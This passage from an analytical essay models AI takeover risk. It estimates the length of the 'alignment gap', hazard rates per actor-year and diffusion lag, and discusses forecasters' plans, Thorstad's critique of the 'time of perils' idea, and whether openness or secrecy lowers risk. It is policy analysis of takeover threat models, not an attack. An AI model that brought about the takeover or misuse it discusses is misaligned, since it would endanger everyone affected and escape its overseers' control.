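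The same distribution gives an estimate of the gap. In 71 percent of cases under Plan D, the safety work takes longer than the one year available. The median time needed in those cases is about five and a half years, so the median gap is about four and a half. Under Plan A, only 34 percent of cases have a gap, but the median gap in those cases is over seven years, because a long slowdown leaves only the hardest versions of the problem unsolved.

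But other beliefs fit Lifland's figures too. The distribution assumes that nobody survives a gap. With the example's hazard rate and a six-month lag instead, the same distribution would give Plan D a takeover risk of only about 40 percent. To get back to Lifland's 75 percent, the time needed would have to be much longer or the hazard rate much higher, and his figures can't show which.

These estimates also can't separate the effect of time from the effect of effort. Lifland's estimates for Plan D and Plan A would also fit if the chance of avoiding takeover depended only on effort, with each of the roughly twelve doublings of safety research between the plans adding just under four percentage points. The two explanations give different results for a six-year takeoff in which safety teams stay as small as under Plan D. The chance of avoiding takeover would be 66 percent based on the distribution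 of time needed, but about 35 percent if only effort mattered.

Plan C's extra five weeks add 2 points on the logarithmic scale but 15 in Lifland's estimates, which also suggests that time can't be the whole explanation.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* separates the effect of extra time from the effect of using it well by comparing slowdowns of the same length. Its author estimates a 95 percent chance of a great future after ten years of a well-executed Plan A, but only 50 percent after ten years in which governments limit computing power without exempting safety research. With no slowdown, the estimate is 20 percent. The time alone therefore adds 30 percentage points, and using it well adds another 45. Lifland's estimate for a great future under Plan A is much lower, at 42 percent, presumably because it also covers badly executed versions.

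The post gives three reasons why ten years can help so little. First, solving alignment well enough might take hundreds or thousands of years of research at human speed, so a slowdown may achieve little if it never produces AI capable of helping. Second, researchers may study the wrong kind of AI. If people had slowed down before the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, they might have had to discard most of what they learned. Third, developers may keep using efficient but unsafe methods, though a deal could ban AI reasoning that humans can't read and let developers use more chips instead.

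These are one forecaster's judgments, not measurements. But if they are roughly right, a distribution for the time needed means little without stated assumptions about the level of effort and the kind of AI available to study.

### How long high risk lasts

Every calculation so far assumes that the danger ends once alignment arrives. Many people who think existential risk in general is very high make a similar assumption. They believe that humanity is in a "time of perils", an idea often attributed to the astronomer Carl Sagan. New technologies make the present unusually dangerous, they think, but the risk will drop to a low level if people survive long enough to learn to manage them. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that this hypothesis is not well supported.

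In his simplest model, every century has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r, so the expected value of the future is v × (1 − r) ÷ r. At a risk of 20 percent a century, the future is worth only four times v, while at 0.1 percent it is worth nearly a thousand times v. If the risk stays high forever, preventing one catastrophe achieves little because another will probably follow. People often assume instead that a higher risk makes prevention more important, as Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023) notes.

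Thorstad then assumes that the risk stays high for some number of centuries and falls afterwards. An action might cut this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 percent to 18 percent. If the risk otherwise stays at 20 percent a century during the perilous period and then drops to 0.1 percent, the action is worth, by his formula, about 20 centuries of human life when the period lasts one century, about eight when it lasts five, and less than half a century when it lasts 20. For the action to be worth much, the perilous period therefore has to be short and the risk afterwards has to be very low.

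People who worry most about AI often expect the danger to be temporary. McAleese, for instance, expects an aligned superintelligence to remove most other risks, which would make the alignment gap the last part of the time of perils. The dangerous period would then last years or decades, and shortening it would be enormously valuable, but this conclusion depends on the assumption that alignment ends the danger.

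That assumption is demanding, as the example shows. After a ten-year gap with a six-month lag, there are 20 actors. If alignment cut each one's hazard rate tenfold, from 5 percent a year to 0.5 percent, the joint rate would still be about 10 percent a year, and catastrophe would be more likely than not within seven years. To bring the joint rate down to 0.1 percent a year, Carlsmith's figure for all the risks other than AI, each actor's rate would have to fall a thousandfold. That is a very high standard for alignment methods alone, especially since an aligned AI can still obey somebody who wants to do harm. If the number of actors were limited, each one's rate would not have to fall as far.

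Thorstad's *Three mistakes* also warns that cumulative risk can make a huge change look small. His formula for repeated risks is

cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − risk per period)^(number of periods)

If each actor-year carries a 5 percent risk, the total risk over 105 actor-years is 99.5 percent, the same as in the table. Halving the hazard rate would lower the risk of the ten-year gap only to 93 percent. Lowering that risk to 10 percent would take a rate of about 0.1 percent per actor-year, one-fiftieth of the original.

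Thorstad adds that people today can't control risks that lie thousands of centuries ahead. This objection is weak for an alignment gap of a few years, because most of the people who decide how to build the AI will still be alive and in charge when the gap ends.

His criticism is also more about the value of reducing the risk than about its size, so someone could accept all of it and still believe that a three-year gap carries a 41 percent risk. A person who mainly wants to protect people alive today has good reason to prevent an AI catastrophe even if humanity faces other dangers in later centuries.

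Published estimates of total risk are a weak test of the example, because many combinations of inputs produce the same total. Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI at about 10 percent this century, according to McAleese's essay. That figure is consistent with a gap of about 14 months, given a six-month lag and a hazard rate of 5 percent. It is equally consistent with a ten-year gap and a hazard rate of 0.1 percent, or with a long gap and a high hazard rate, if such a gap is unlikely to occur.

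### Which assumptions matter most

Changing the inputs one at a time from the same starting case is a fair way to compare them. In the table, that case has a three-year gap, a six-month lag and a known hazard rate of 5 percent, which together give a risk of 41 percent.

| What changes | From | To | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gap | 1 year | 10 years | 7% to 99.5% |
| Hazard rate per actor-year | 0.5% | 9.5% | 5% to 63% |
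| Diffusion lag | 2 years | 3 months | 18% to 62% |
| Knowledge of the hazard rate | Known to be 5% | 0.5% or 9.5%, shared by all | 41% to 34% |

The total risk depends most on the length of the gap, partly because exposure grows almost with the square of that length. Doubling the gap multiplies exposure by 3.7, while halving the lag multiplies it by about 1.9. Doubling the hazard rate has the same effect on the total risk as doubling exposure.

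The ranking of the inputs also depends on how wide a range is reasonable for each. The hazard rate has the least evidence behind it, and a range of 0.5 to 9.5 percent may be much too narrow. Gan's racing scenario implies an average rate of about 31 percent per actor-year, which would raise the risk of the three-year gap to 96 percent. At 0.1 percent, the risk would be about 1 percent. With a range that wide, the hazard rate matters as much as the length of the gap. Shared uncertainty has the smallest effect for a three-year gap, but it lowers the risk of a ten-year gap by nearly 30 percentage points, more than changing the lag from six months to two years does.

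Policies often change several inputs at once. Plan A would make nearly all AI research public, and *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates that secret projects could then use about 38 percent of the progress in capabilities, compared with 7 percent under the tightest security. Full transparency would also give outsiders about 90 percent of the information they need to judge safety, compared with almost none under the tightest security. Openness therefore shortens the diffusion lag but may also shorten the gap between dangerous AI and reliable alignment or defence.

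If openness cut the lag in the three-year example from six months to three, exposure would rise from 10.5 actor-years to 19.5. If it also cut the gap from three years to two, exposure would fall to nine actor-years, slightly less than under secrecy. Shortening the gap by only six months would leave exposure at 13.75 actor-years, and the risk would be higher than under secrecy. To reduce risk, openness would therefore have to speed up alignment a great deal, unless inspectors can stop secret projects from using what they learn from open ones.
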